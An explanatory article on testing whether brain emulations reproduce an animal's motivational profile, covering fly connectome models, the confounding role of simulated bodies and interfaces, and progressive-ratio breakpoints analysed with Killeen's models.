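# Animal motivation tests as checks on the reward circuitry of a brain emulation

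## Brain emulation, reward circuits and the idea of a motivational profile

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces what a particular brain does by simulating how its neurons act on one another, down to a level of detail that the builders choose. Nobody has emulated a rodent's brain or a person's. The closest attempts are models of a millimetre-long worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. The recent fly models start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses (the junctions across which neurons signal).

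People who hope to emulate humans one day tend to ask whether the copy would remember and reason like the original, but it would also have to care about the same things. A copied rat with sharp senses and a good memory for mazes but no interest in food would be a bad copy, and it might be sick.

Experimental psychologists have long measured how living animals respond to rewards. They count how often a rat will press a lever for a sugar pellet, or film its face as sugar water touches its tongue. An emulated animal with a simulated body could take the same tests, and researchers could compare its scores with those of the animal it came from. Together, the scores describe a motivational profile: what an animal seeks, how hard it works for it, and how this changes with its internal state (bodily conditions such as hunger and thirst).

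### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes its definitions of simulation and emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Given the same inputs and starting conditions as the real system, a simulation produces the same outputs, whether or not its internal causes are the same. An emulation produces the same outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

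Their illustration is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a program fitted to a month of lever-press records from a hungry rat may reproduce the pressing rate very closely. But nothing in the program represents hunger, so there is no reason to expect it to slow down once the rat has eaten.

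Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for the minimum properties a model needs to count as an emulation. A model can meet this baseline and still be inaccurate, so they treat faithfulness as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure against the biological original. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

A brain model can be graded on a set of scales. Some concern how the model represents the brain, such as the accuracy of its wiring and the variety of its cell types, and others concern the behaviour it produces. Three of the scales bear directly on motivation, including plasticity, the capacity of connections to change, and neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine adjust how neurons respond to their other inputs.

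| Level | Plasticity | Neuromodulation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Fixed connections | None | None |
| Low | Short-term changes only | One chemical, for example dopamine | Simple responses to stimuli |
| Higher | Lasting changes that depend on the timing of activity | Several interacting chemicals | Feedback between simple systems |
| Highest | Connections also grow and disappear | Interacting systems with feedback | Complex behaviour |

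Because the scales are separate, a model can do well on one and badly on a neighbouring one. In 2024, Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, led the development of a fly brain model with more than 127,400 neurons, wired according to the connectome. It predicts many results of feeding and grooming experiments, but its dopamine neurons only excite their targets, as any excitatory cell would. Such a model can get the response to sugar right without having any mechanism for dopamine to change how strongly sugar attracts the fly from one day to the next.

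### Maps of the fly and the mouse

The fruit fly's nervous system is now well mapped. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published its map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. That map left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. Anyone modelling the brain alone therefore has to guess how a decision to approach food becomes walking. In June 2026 a team led by laboratories at Harvard Medical School and Princeton published a map of the brain and cord together, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). A male counterpart followed in September. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Even with AI tracing the cells, the male map took the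 equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

Mapping of the mouse brain is much less advanced. In April 2025 Princeton University (2025) announced a map of more than half a billion connections in one cubic millimetre of tissue, mostly visual cortex, from a mouse that had watched video clips while a microscope recorded its neurons. The volume holds about 120,000 neurons. Software found the connections, and by January 2025 people had checked and corrected a little over 1,700 of the outgoing fibres. The whole brain is some 500 times larger than the mapped volume (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*). The existing atlas of the entire mouse brain is not a wiring diagram. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* describes it as a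 survey of the types and locations of more than 32 million cells.

The mapped cube is also in the wrong place for studying reward. The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* (2023) describes a more relevant plan to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of the loop that runs through the cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. The basal ganglia include some of the main reward structures. That volume is still only 2–3% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain in the same five years would take 40 to 50 electron microscopes, compared with the project's two.

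Brain models come after the brain maps they are built from. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish were three to eight years away. Its example of a mouse model covered a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons.

More wiring data will not fill every gap, because electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells and where they touch but very little of their chemistry. A map can show that a dopamine neuron contacts a given cell without showing which dopamine receptors that cell carries, and some receptors make a cell more excitable while others make it less so. Modellers have to take the missing facts from other experiments or assume them. Motivation depends heavily on these facts, so a reward test would check a part of the model that its builders had partly guessed.

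### Wanting, liking and learning

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed dividing reward into three parts, which *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, defines. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the motivation for a reward, the pull that the reward or a cue for it has on behaviour. Liking is the pleasure the reward itself gives. Learning covers the associations and predictions about future rewards that an animal draws from past ones.

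Animals usually want what they like, so the evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from brain manipulations that change one without the other. Rats whose forebrain has been surgically disconnected from the brainstem still make the characteristic facial expressions in response to a sweet taste, as do infants born without most of the forebrain. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* describes this as strong evidence that the forebrain is not the only source of liking. Two forebrain structures also contribute: the nucleus accumbens, low in the front of the brain, and the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output. Morphine injected into the accumbens makes rats show more of the positive taste reactions. A related drug that acts on the same opioid receptors triggers voracious eating, especially of sweet or fatty food.

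Wanting depends on a different chemical, dopamine. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to the accumbens and neighbouring regions, and Berridge and Robinson hold that this pathway makes rewards and their cues attractive. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes them as saying that liking comes from "smaller and fragile neural systems, and is not dependent on dopamine". The accumbens is therefore involved in both wanting and liking, through different chemistry. An emulated rat with a perfectly wired accumbens and badly modelled dopamine might react normally to sugar on its tongue but make no effort to get any.

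Berridge and Robinson put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the core reaction, which may be unconscious, and drop the marks when they mean pleasure that someone feels. In the laboratory, researchers score "liking" by counting taste reactions. The count doesn't show whether a rat or an emulation feels anything.

Some neuroscientists doubt that the split between wanting a reward and liking it goes very deep. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that a single specification of a reward, inherited or learned, accounts for both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion when it arrives. This is efficient for evolution because the genes have to specify each goal only once. The disagreement is about mechanism, so researchers can still score effort and taste reactions separately.

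A larger dispute concerns dopamine. On the rival account it chiefly carries a learning signal, a "reward prediction error", an idea that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague put into its best-known form in 1997:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the animal expected in its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects in the new one, and γ is a number slightly below one that discounts delayed rewards. An unexpected pellet makes δ positive, a fully predicted pellet leaves it at zero, and a predicted pellet that doesn't arrive makes it negative. The animal then uses δ to revise its expectations.

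The wanting and learning accounts differ on how soon a rise in dopamine should affect behaviour. If researchers raise dopamine in a rat that already knows what a cue means, the cue should immediately motivate the rat more strongly on the wanting account. If dopamine only supports learning, little should change until the rat has had new experience to learn from. Dopamine may well do both, but a modeller who includes it only as a teaching signal could end up with an emulated rat that learns where the sugar is but lacks the motivation to fetch it.

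Flies have no accumbens, and much of their reward learning takes place in the mushroom body, where about 2,000 small neurons on each side of the brain represent odours and other cues. Dopamine neurons change the strength of the connections from those cells to the output neurons that favour approach or avoidance. Whether flies also have separate wanting and liking is less clear. *Immediate perception of a reward is distinct from the reward's long-term salience* compares two very similar sugars, D-arabinose, which appeals to flies on contact, and L-arabinose, which they later remember. The paper likens the first effect to liking and the second to wanting. The parallel is suggestive but loose, since a lasting memory is closer to what Berridge and Robinson call learning than to effort.

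### Two reasons to stop pressing a lever

A count of lever presses can't by itself distinguish a loss of motivation from a motor fault. For example, a rat might press a lever sixty times in a session for sugar, while two faulty emulations of it both give up after ten. In one emulation, sugar has lost its value, and the animal walks away even when a dish of it is put under its nose. The other still wants sugar as much as the original rat did, but it stops because its simulated paw moves so slowly that each pellet takes several times as long to earn.

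The emulation that ignores the dish lacks motivational fidelity, meaning its motivational profile no longer matches the original's. The one with the slow paw lacks sensorimotor fidelity, meaning its sensing and movement don't match the original's, regardless of what the animal is motivated to do. The first needs a repair in the reward circuits, and the second perhaps in a few lines of code for the simulated muscles.

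Real faults will not always affect only one kind of fidelity. Dopamine also helps to govern movement, as the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease shows, so a single error in modelling it could damage both kinds. Hunger is also difficult to emulate because it begins largely outside the brain, in the gut, the fat stores and the blood. An emulated brain gets hungry only if its interface supplies the right signals. The interface is the set of rules that turn simulated events into neural input and neural output into movements of the simulated body. Its designers can make an animal look unmotivated by leaving out a hormone. They can also make it look more lifelike than the brain model justifies, which is the concern about a 2026 demonstration of a fly brain model in a simulated body.

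### Testing for likeness

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) makes the most direct case for testing emulations by what they do. Linssen and Koene both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, and they assume that human emulation will one day succeed. Whoever builds an emulation must decide how many compartments to give each neuron, how short to make each time step and how many bits to use for each number, and every improvement costs money. Some of these choices change how the network behaves. If the time step is too long, for instance, simulated neurons start to fire in sync when real ones would not. Nobody can tell in advance which simplifications are harmless, so Linssen and Koene propose to find out with a large battery of tests, some of the network's activity and some of behaviour.

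They define fidelity as how closely the emulation matches the original, so the target is the original's profile of scores, including its weaknesses. If a person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Likewise, an emulated rat that works twice as hard for sugar as the original fails as badly as one that works half as hard, even if the first looks healthier.

Linssen and Koene also warn that even a comprehensive battery is "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for fidelity. There is no agreed list of tests or passing score, and each test needs checking for reliability and validity. They add that a person who has left a biological body behind may well come to have different needs, desires and goals, however good the copy, a difficulty that affects motivation tests most. They propose running a first battery straight after the upload, under defined conditions, before such changes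 build up. This would help with slow changes of outlook, but not with an appetite that is missing from the start because the simulated body has no stomach.

Most of their examples are cognitive tests for humans, such as remembering which letter appeared a few steps back in a sequence, or naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. None of them measures how hard someone will work for a reward. Animal laboratories have many such measures, because animals cannot report their motives and researchers had to infer them from behaviour.

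There are stronger reasons to begin with animals. The fly has a finished connectome and no mammal does, and Zanichelli and colleagues want validated emulations of small animals before anyone commits the money a mammal would require. Experimenters can also starve a fly for a day or block a rat's dopamine and check whether the emulation changes in the same way. Mistakes in animal emulations also matter less, or at least matter to fewer people. Linssen and Koene raise the possibility that cheap human emulations could predispose their subjects to mental disorders, including kinds that do not occur in nature. A failure of the reward system would be an obvious candidate, and it would be better to discover it in a fly emulation than in a human one.

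Even with animals, the original's motivational profile has to be recorded during life, because mapping destroys the brain. After the animal dies, technicians fix its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that join structure and function from one individual as exceptionally rare. The flies behind the existing connectomes are dead, so on any test they were not given in life, their emulations can only be compared with other flies. Genetically identical flies still differ in how readily they turn left or right and how strongly light attracts them, and these differences last for days. An emulation could therefore match the average for its species and still be a poor likeness of the fly it came from.

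## How a simulated body can produce the right behaviour with the wrong brain

When a fly walks to a drop of sugar and drinks it, the behaviour comes at the end of a chain. Sense organs turn the smell and taste into neural activity. The brain puts a value on what it has sensed, depending on the fly's internal state and its memories. Other neurons turn the resulting decision into commands to the muscles. The body turns the commands into movement, which changes what the fly smells next. Leaving out that feedback, the chain is

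behaviour = Body(Motor(Value(Senses(stimulus), internal state, memory)))

A motivation test is meant to check the Value link, but the experimenter only sees the output of Body. Suppose, for simplicity, that each link multiplies the signal by some number and that the product sets how fast the fly walks to the sugar. An emulation that values sugar half as much as the original did will still walk at the right speed if its motor link doubles every command. If it walks at half the right speed, the error could be in any of the four links, because a single speed measurement can't determine four separate multipliers.

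In a living fly, all four links develop together. The fly models of 2026 take them from different laboratories, and whoever joins them has to design the interface. People tend to adjust that interface until the simulated fly's behaviour looks right, which can hide a mistake in an earlier link.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up working on brain emulation, released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand towards pieces of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Eon Systems published a technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which explains how the fly works but doesn't mention the 91% figure.

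The brain is the connectome model whose development Philip Shiu led before he became Eon's head of engineering. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints that another group had already published.

The brain model and the simulated body take turns. When the fly's leg touches sugar, the program activates the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons, and when virtual dust settles on the antennae, it activates neurons that sense touch there. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few cells, most of them descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. The types DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, others control forward speed and grooming, and the program treats activity in a motor neuron of the proboscis (the fly's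 feeding tube) as eating. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies convert these few signals into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes the sensory input, and the cycle repeats.

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord turn their signals into leg movements. Eon's simulated fly has no nerve cord. The company compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but a car moves forward no matter what presses the accelerator. Similarly, the simulated fly could move correctly even if the brain activity behind its signals were wrong.

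Eon Systems acknowledges that it chose the mappings between brain and body by hand and "somewhat arbitrarily". These mappings include how strongly a taste excites a given neuron and how far a given burst of firing turns the body. The company also acknowledges that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. This gap is more serious for a study of motivation, because it leaves the Value link with almost no input. A virtual fly that has just eaten will respond to the next piece of banana much as it did to the first.

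Critics thought the video showed very little about the fly's brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward) could replace the connectome with much the same result. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in walking and balance smooths out noisy or badly timed signals, so even a random generator could be made to look like a fly. The scenes may also be so simple that only one action is possible at each step. The foundation wants modellers to score an emulation on how closely its internal activity matches a living brain's, whether or not the simulated fly reaches the food.

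None of this counts against the brain model itself, whose results on feeding and grooming still hold. But putting it in this particular body added little evidence that it was right. Shiu conceded much of this in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, agreeing that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and suggesting calling it an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

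In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd model to show how much a body and a trained interface can contribute to behaviour. They used an artificial neural network to connect the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly body. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher score, in this case for matching the leg movements of a real fly. The worm's own connections stayed fixed. After training, the model walked realistically.

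So realistic walking can't show that a model contains the right brain. Brunton and colleagues go further and say that all the learning happened in the trained network, and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome. They didn't test this. One of the three reviewers whose comments the journal *eLife* published asked them to, suggesting a random network, a shuffled copy of the connectome or some simpler system. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether the worm's wiring helped. Another reviewer pointed out that worms move by bending rhythmically, so the connectome could have supplied a useful rhythm for stepping.

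The remaining reviewer doubted that the trick would work as easily for less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight, and asked how the team would have recognised a useless model if they hadn't built it to be useless. Anyone who puts an emulated fly brain in a fly body faces the same question.

The sphinx illustrates a risk of training. It does not describe Eon's fly, whose mappings the company says it chose by hand. If engineers put a trainable network between the brain and the legs and reward it for reaching sugar, the fly will probably reach sugar regardless of the value the brain model assigns to it. Hobbyists produced a milder case in September 2026, when they used the new male connectome to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that the fly in one popular video made little use of visual input because its maker had overtrained it on a single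 music track.

### An untrained nervous system that finds odours

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used no training. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female connectome that includes the nerve cord, and kept every neural parameter at its value in Shiu's earlier model. They wrote the interface by hand and used the same rules for every network they compared. Their simulated flies walked through nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources, and most of the arenas had walls in the way. The average fly reached 30.25 of the sources, or 95%.

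As a control, the team shuffled which neurons connect to which. Each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, and excitatory neurons stayed excitatory. The rewired flies reached only 18% of the sources. The odours, the body and the rules were the same, so the change in wiring must have caused the drop.

Another control tested whether the flies were using their senses. The team recorded the leg commands from each run, turned the fly 30 degrees at the start and played the commands back with the senses disconnected. The replays reached 2% of the odour sources. Flies that started at the same angle with working senses reached 94%, so they were correcting their course as they went.

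This is much better evidence than a video of a fly eating. It still leaves open which part of the system steers. In this model the leg neurons don't work out which way to turn towards an odour. A hand-written rule compares the odour on the two sides of the head and shortens the strides on the stronger side, which turns the fly towards the source. When the brain favours approach, the rule multiplies those strides by

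1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

Here e is the difference in odour between left and right, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The brain's only contribution to this turn is v, the "valence". The program calculates v by counting the spikes of the mushroom-body output neurons that favour approach, subtracting the spikes of those that favour avoidance, and dividing by a constant.

The rescaling of e is so steep that a 1% difference between the two sides produces the full turning signal. In the intact network, v averaged 1.41, which was enough to reach the program's limit of a 70% cut in stride. After rewiring, v was 0.11, so the strides shrank by 9% at most.

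*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt this loop to find out how much depended on v. The rebuilt fly performed worse than the original, but the differences between the networks followed the same pattern. With the odour rule switched off, the intact fly found no more sources than a random walk, although its brain still produced the full valence. Muñoz Arias then switched the rule back on and fixed v at 1 for every network.

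| Network | Sources reached (of 32), Minnick and colleagues | Rebuild by Muñoz Arias | Rebuild with v fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk, no network | 2.20 | 1.9 | |

With v fixed, the flies navigated just as well with a shuffled nervous system or no working mushroom body. Minnick and colleagues had found much the same in a smaller arena, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. Muñoz Arias describes this kind of rewired control as "only as specific as the interface it runs through". Here, the control shows that the real wiring matters, but only for the size of one number.

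Muñoz Arias built a simulated fly that steered only through its descending neurons, with no odour rule. It found 5 of the 32 sources, and replaying its commands without sensory input did about as well.

### Approaching an odour without wanting it

Wanting an odour should depend on the reward it predicts, but in this model v hardly depends on the odour at all. The fly's approach to 95% of the odours in its world is therefore poor evidence of wanting, even though approach is a standard measure of it. Minnick and colleagues tested the network without the body, giving it two odours that activate entirely different receptors. Each excited 68% of the mushroom-body cells that represent odours, and 90% of the most active cells were the same for both. The output neurons fired about 2,400 times per presentation, whichever odour was presented. Once started, the activity continued after the input stopped.

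In the arenas, too, the output hardly varied from run to run. The flies approached because v stayed at a high positive value while the rule steered them. Such a fly cannot prefer the smell of ripe fruit to any other smell. The team could make the responses more selective by weakening one class of synapse, but the navigation results come from the unmodified network.

The model also does not include hunger or the slower chemical effects of dopamine. The odour sources contained no food, and the fly did not have to give up anything it might have preferred to keep in order to reach one.

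Even if the valence v did measure the pull of an odour, counting the sources reached would be a poor way to detect a fault in it. In the smaller arena, flies without a working mushroom body found all three sources whether the team fixed v at 1.44 or at 0.7. An emulation with half the original's valence would therefore have got a perfect score.

### Rules for a motivation test

Researchers should set the interface between the emulated brain and the simulated body before the test, and leave it unchanged once food appears in the arena. They should preferably set it using behaviour unrelated to reward. For example, they could stimulate a steering neuron in living flies, measure how far the flies turn, and make the simulated body turn equally far when the same neuron is stimulated in the emulation. Eon Systems suggests collecting recordings of this kind.

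An interface fixed early can still bias a test, as the odour rule shows. If a rule already turns the body towards food, a test of approach partly tests the rule. The choice of neurons to read also matters. When Minnick and colleagues trained their flies to avoid an odour, the flies turned away under the readout described above, but nearly all still went to the odour when the program added up all the output neurons' spikes.

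The emulation should also beat many rewired copies of itself on the same test. Muñoz Arias points out that with only five copies, the real network will fall outside their range by chance one time in three. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) used 1,000 copies.

Shuffling can also give the copies an unfair advantage. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) describes simulations in which foraging agents evolved over 600 generations. Standard shuffling methods sent more than 10% of the smell neurons' output straight to the descending neurons, compared with 0.012% in the real wiring. Fitness averaged over the whole run did not clearly differ, but by the end the agents with shuffled brains had overtaken those with the real wiring. When Park left the sensory and motor connections alone and shuffled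 only the wiring between them, the gap nearly disappeared on average.

The opposite problem is a comparison that puts the shuffled wiring at a disadvantage. Modellers often adjust unmeasured properties, such as how excitable each cell is, until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the shuffled versions. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, recommends tuning each network separately, within limits set by measurements on real flies. In one mushroom-body model, separate tuning turned a nine-point lead in memory accuracy for part of the real wiring into a nine-point deficit. Liu attributes this result to the model rather than the fly, because the model failed to learn at realistic settings even with the real wiring.

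Minnick and colleagues didn't tune their neurons, but they used the intact network to choose the constant that scales v. When Muñoz Arias set the scale separately for each network, in a model of the male fly, the rewired flies found 23.6 sources and the intact ones found 19.7. This suggests that some of the gap between 95% and 18% could depend on the scaling, but it doesn't overturn the original comparison, because the male connectome differs from the female one.

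Finally, both sides of the comparison should require the same movement. Muñoz Arias also tested one female nervous system with different simulated muscles and motors, keeping the walking controller the same. The fly walked at 11.1 millimetres per second with a simple motor and at 4.6 with a more realistic pair of muscles. Anyone who used walking speed to measure how much the fly wanted sugar would have wrongly concluded that the change to muscles had more than halved its motivation.

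Researchers can get around this by first comparing the emulation with itself. For example, they could have it walk the same path to the same drop of sugar before and after a meal, and check whether its speed falls by the same proportion as the original animal's. If the links in the chain multiplied, and the meal affected only Value, the contributions of the senses, motor commands and body would cancel out of that proportion. But real links have limits. A stride can only get so long, and a fly that already finds every source can't find more. The task therefore has to be moderately difficult, so that the animal's performance can rise or fall.

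## Progressive-ratio breakpoints: how much work an animal will do for a reward

In a progressive-ratio test, the work required for each reward increases until the animal gives up, so the animal's performance always has room to rise or fall. A rat might press a lever once for its first drop of sugar water, twice for the second and four times for the third. The last requirement the rat completes before giving up is its breakpoint, which researchers commonly read as a measure of how much it wants the reward.

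The method goes back to *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength* (Hodos, 1961). Hodos trained four rats and increased the number of presses required by a fixed amount after each reward. The last ratio the rats completed varied with the concentration and volume of the reward and with how deprived they were.

Many laboratories have since replaced the fixed steps with a formula. For the nth reward, the animal must make 5e^(0.2n) − 5 responses, rounded to the nearest whole number. This gives 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25, 32, 40 and so on, reaching 95 at the fifteenth reward and 178 at the eighteenth. By then each requirement is nearly a quarter larger than the one before, which makes the scores coarse. If a rat stops after completing 95 presses for its last reward and its emulation earns one more, the emulation scores 118.

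### Deciding when an animal has stopped

A rat usually grooms, wanders off and sometimes comes back before it stops working for good, so researchers have to decide how long a pause counts as giving up. Hodos and Kalman (1963), in *Effects of increment size and reinforcer volume on progressive ratio performance*, waited 15 minutes and called the resulting breaking point "arbitrarily defined". Limits still vary widely. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Accumbal Adenosine A2A Receptors Enhance Cognitive Flexibility by Facilitating Strategy Shifting*, ended a mouse's session after three minutes without a press. In *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors*, the session ended only when a rat had gone 60 minutes without completing a ratio.

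It also matters whether the clock restarts at each press or only at each reward. In *A ventral hippocampus to nucleus accumbens pathway regulates impulsivity*, the session ended when a rat went 20 minutes without earning a pellet. An emulated rat whose slow paw limits it to one press every four seconds can make only 300 presses in that time, so it can't get past a requirement of 300 however much it wants the food. Under the three-minute rule it could continue, because each press would restart the clock.

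Limits on the whole session also favour fast animals. Hailwood, Heath and colleagues (2018), in *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, gave 24 rats up to 45 minutes to work for food pellets by touching a screen. With three pellets for each completed ratio, 14 rats were still working when the time ran out, compared with 7 when the reward was one pellet. The breakpoints of those 14 show how far they got in 45 minutes, and a quicker rat with the same appetite would have got further.

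The evidence on step size is mixed. Hodos and Kalman's four rats reached higher breakpoints when the requirement rose in larger steps, although they earned far fewer rewards. *Effects of step-size and break-point criterion on progressive-ratio performance* (Stafford and Branch, 1998) found that step size had almost no effect on pigeons' breakpoints. The number of ratios the birds completed was roughly inversely proportional to the step size, so the breakpoint, which is the product of the two, stayed roughly constant. Breakpoints were higher when Stafford and Branch waited 15 minutes instead of 5 before ending a session.

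Fullness may explain part of the disagreement. When the work required for each reward rises in small steps, an animal collects many rewards before the work becomes demanding. Hodos and Kalman found that larger drinks raised the breakpoint when the steps were large but lowered it when the steps were small, because the rats filled up.

The lever also affects how an animal performs on a progressive ratio. *The Isolation of Motivational, Motoric, and Schedule Effects on Operant Performance* (Brackney, Cheung and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier experiment by Skjoldager, Pierre and Mittleman in which a higher, stiffer lever made rats pause for longer and press more slowly. A comparison between an emulation and its original therefore has to use the same lever, ratio steps and stopping rule for both.

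### Killeen's model

Even under identical rules, a breakpoint can't distinguish a slow animal from an indifferent one. In 1994 the psychologist Peter Killeen published a theory, the Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement, that offers a way to do so. According to the theory, a reward excites behaviour for a time, the body limits how fast the animal can respond, and the schedule determines how much of the excited behaviour goes into the lever. Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, give the version for an animal that must always make the same number of responses, N, for each reward:

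rate = ζ/δ − N/a

The motor parameter, δ, is the shortest time in which the animal can make one response. The motivational parameter, a, is the number of seconds of activity that one reward produces. The coupling, ζ, is 1 if all of that activity goes into the lever, and the formula then becomes

rate = 1/δ − N/a

An animal limited only by the time each response takes, *δ* seconds, would respond at the rate 1/*δ*. The term *N*/*a* is how much the rate falls because one reward has to sustain *N* responses. The rate reaches zero when *N* = *a*/*δ*, the number of responses that fit into *a* seconds of activity.

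Suppose a rat has a = 100 seconds and δ = 0.25 seconds. It starts at nearly four responses a second and stops when a reward requires 400 responses. One emulation of the rat takes twice as long to make each response, and another gets half as much activation from each reward.

| Responses required per reward | Original rat, responses per second | Slow emulation (δ = 0.5 s) | Less motivated emulation (a = 50 s) |
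|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both emulations have a breakpoint of 200, but the slow one is slow from the start, while the less motivated one starts at full speed and slows down quickly. The full response-rate curve can therefore distinguish these two faults even though they give the same breakpoint.

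An emulation can also match the original's breakpoint with the wrong parameters. With a = 200 seconds and δ = 0.5 seconds, it would stop at 400, like the original, even though it moved at half the speed and got twice the activation from each reward.

Something similar may have happened in living mice. Tsutsui-Kimura, Takiue and colleagues (2017), in *Dysfunction of ventrolateral striatal dopamine receptor type 2-expressing medium spiny neurons*, used a toxin gene to disable one class of neurons in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. At first, the mice completed fewer trials of a food-rewarded task. As the damage spread to neighbouring areas, their trial counts returned to normal, but they also became hyperactive and impulsive, which may have hidden the loss of motivation.

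### Adding the pauses

Animals pause after each reward, and the pauses lengthen as the number of responses required for the next reward rises. Killeen, Posadas-Sanchez and colleagues (2009), in *Progressive ratio schedules of reinforcement*, found that pigeons' response rates fell in a straight line when the requirement rose by equal steps, but tailed off gradually when each requirement was a multiple of the last.

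In 2012 Killeen and Christopher Bradshaw published a model designed for progressive ratios, which Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues fitted to their own rats. If T is the total time from one reward to the next, including the pause, the model has three equations:

pause = T₀ + k × T(previous)

pressing rate = 1 / [δ × (1 + T(previous)/a)]

overall rate = N/T

T₀ is the shortest pause, and k determines how much of the previous delay carries over into the next pause. After a reward that took a long time to earn, the animal pauses longer and presses more slowly, so the next reward takes even longer. If there are no pauses and N stays the same, T settles at the value where T = Nδ(1 + T/a), which rearranges to the simpler formula, N/T = 1/δ − N/a.

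The pressing rate starts near 1/δ and falls to half that when the previous reward took a seconds to earn. Once rewards take much longer than that, the rate is roughly a/(δ × T(previous)), so it depends only on the ratio of a to δ, and either doubling δ or halving a would halve it. The early rewards, which take few presses, therefore provide most of the information for telling a motor fault from a motivational one.

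The pressing rate in this model never reaches zero. The delays grow until a pause exceeds the experimenter's limit or the session ends, so the breakpoint depends on these time limits as well as all four parameters.

### Hunger, corn oil and three ways to change a breakpoint

Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues trained 24 rats kept hungry at 80% of their normal weight. Half worked for sugar solution and half for corn oil, in daily 40-minute sessions. When the rats later had free access to ordinary food in their home cages, the breakpoint and a fell for both rewards, while δ showed no reliable change. This result would be expected if a measures motivation and δ measures movement. However, all the rats did the hungry sessions first, so age and practice could have contributed.

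A breakpoint can miss a large difference between two rewards. When the hungry rats received a drug-free injection, one timed measure averaged 70 seconds for corn oil and 23 seconds for sugar, but the average breakpoints, 174 and 163, were not reliably different.

The model can account for this. The corn-oil rats paused for longer, possibly because they had to groom the oil off their faces. They also took an average of 0.44 seconds per response, compared with 0.21 for the other group, though this difference was too variable to be sure of. Putting each group's average parameters into the three equations and running the schedule for 40 minutes gives both groups a final ratio of 145, because the longer pauses and slower presses cancel the corn-oil rats' threefold advantage in a. Averages are a crude input, since every rat had its own parameters, but the calculation shows that the model can predict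 equal breakpoints for animals with very different motivation.

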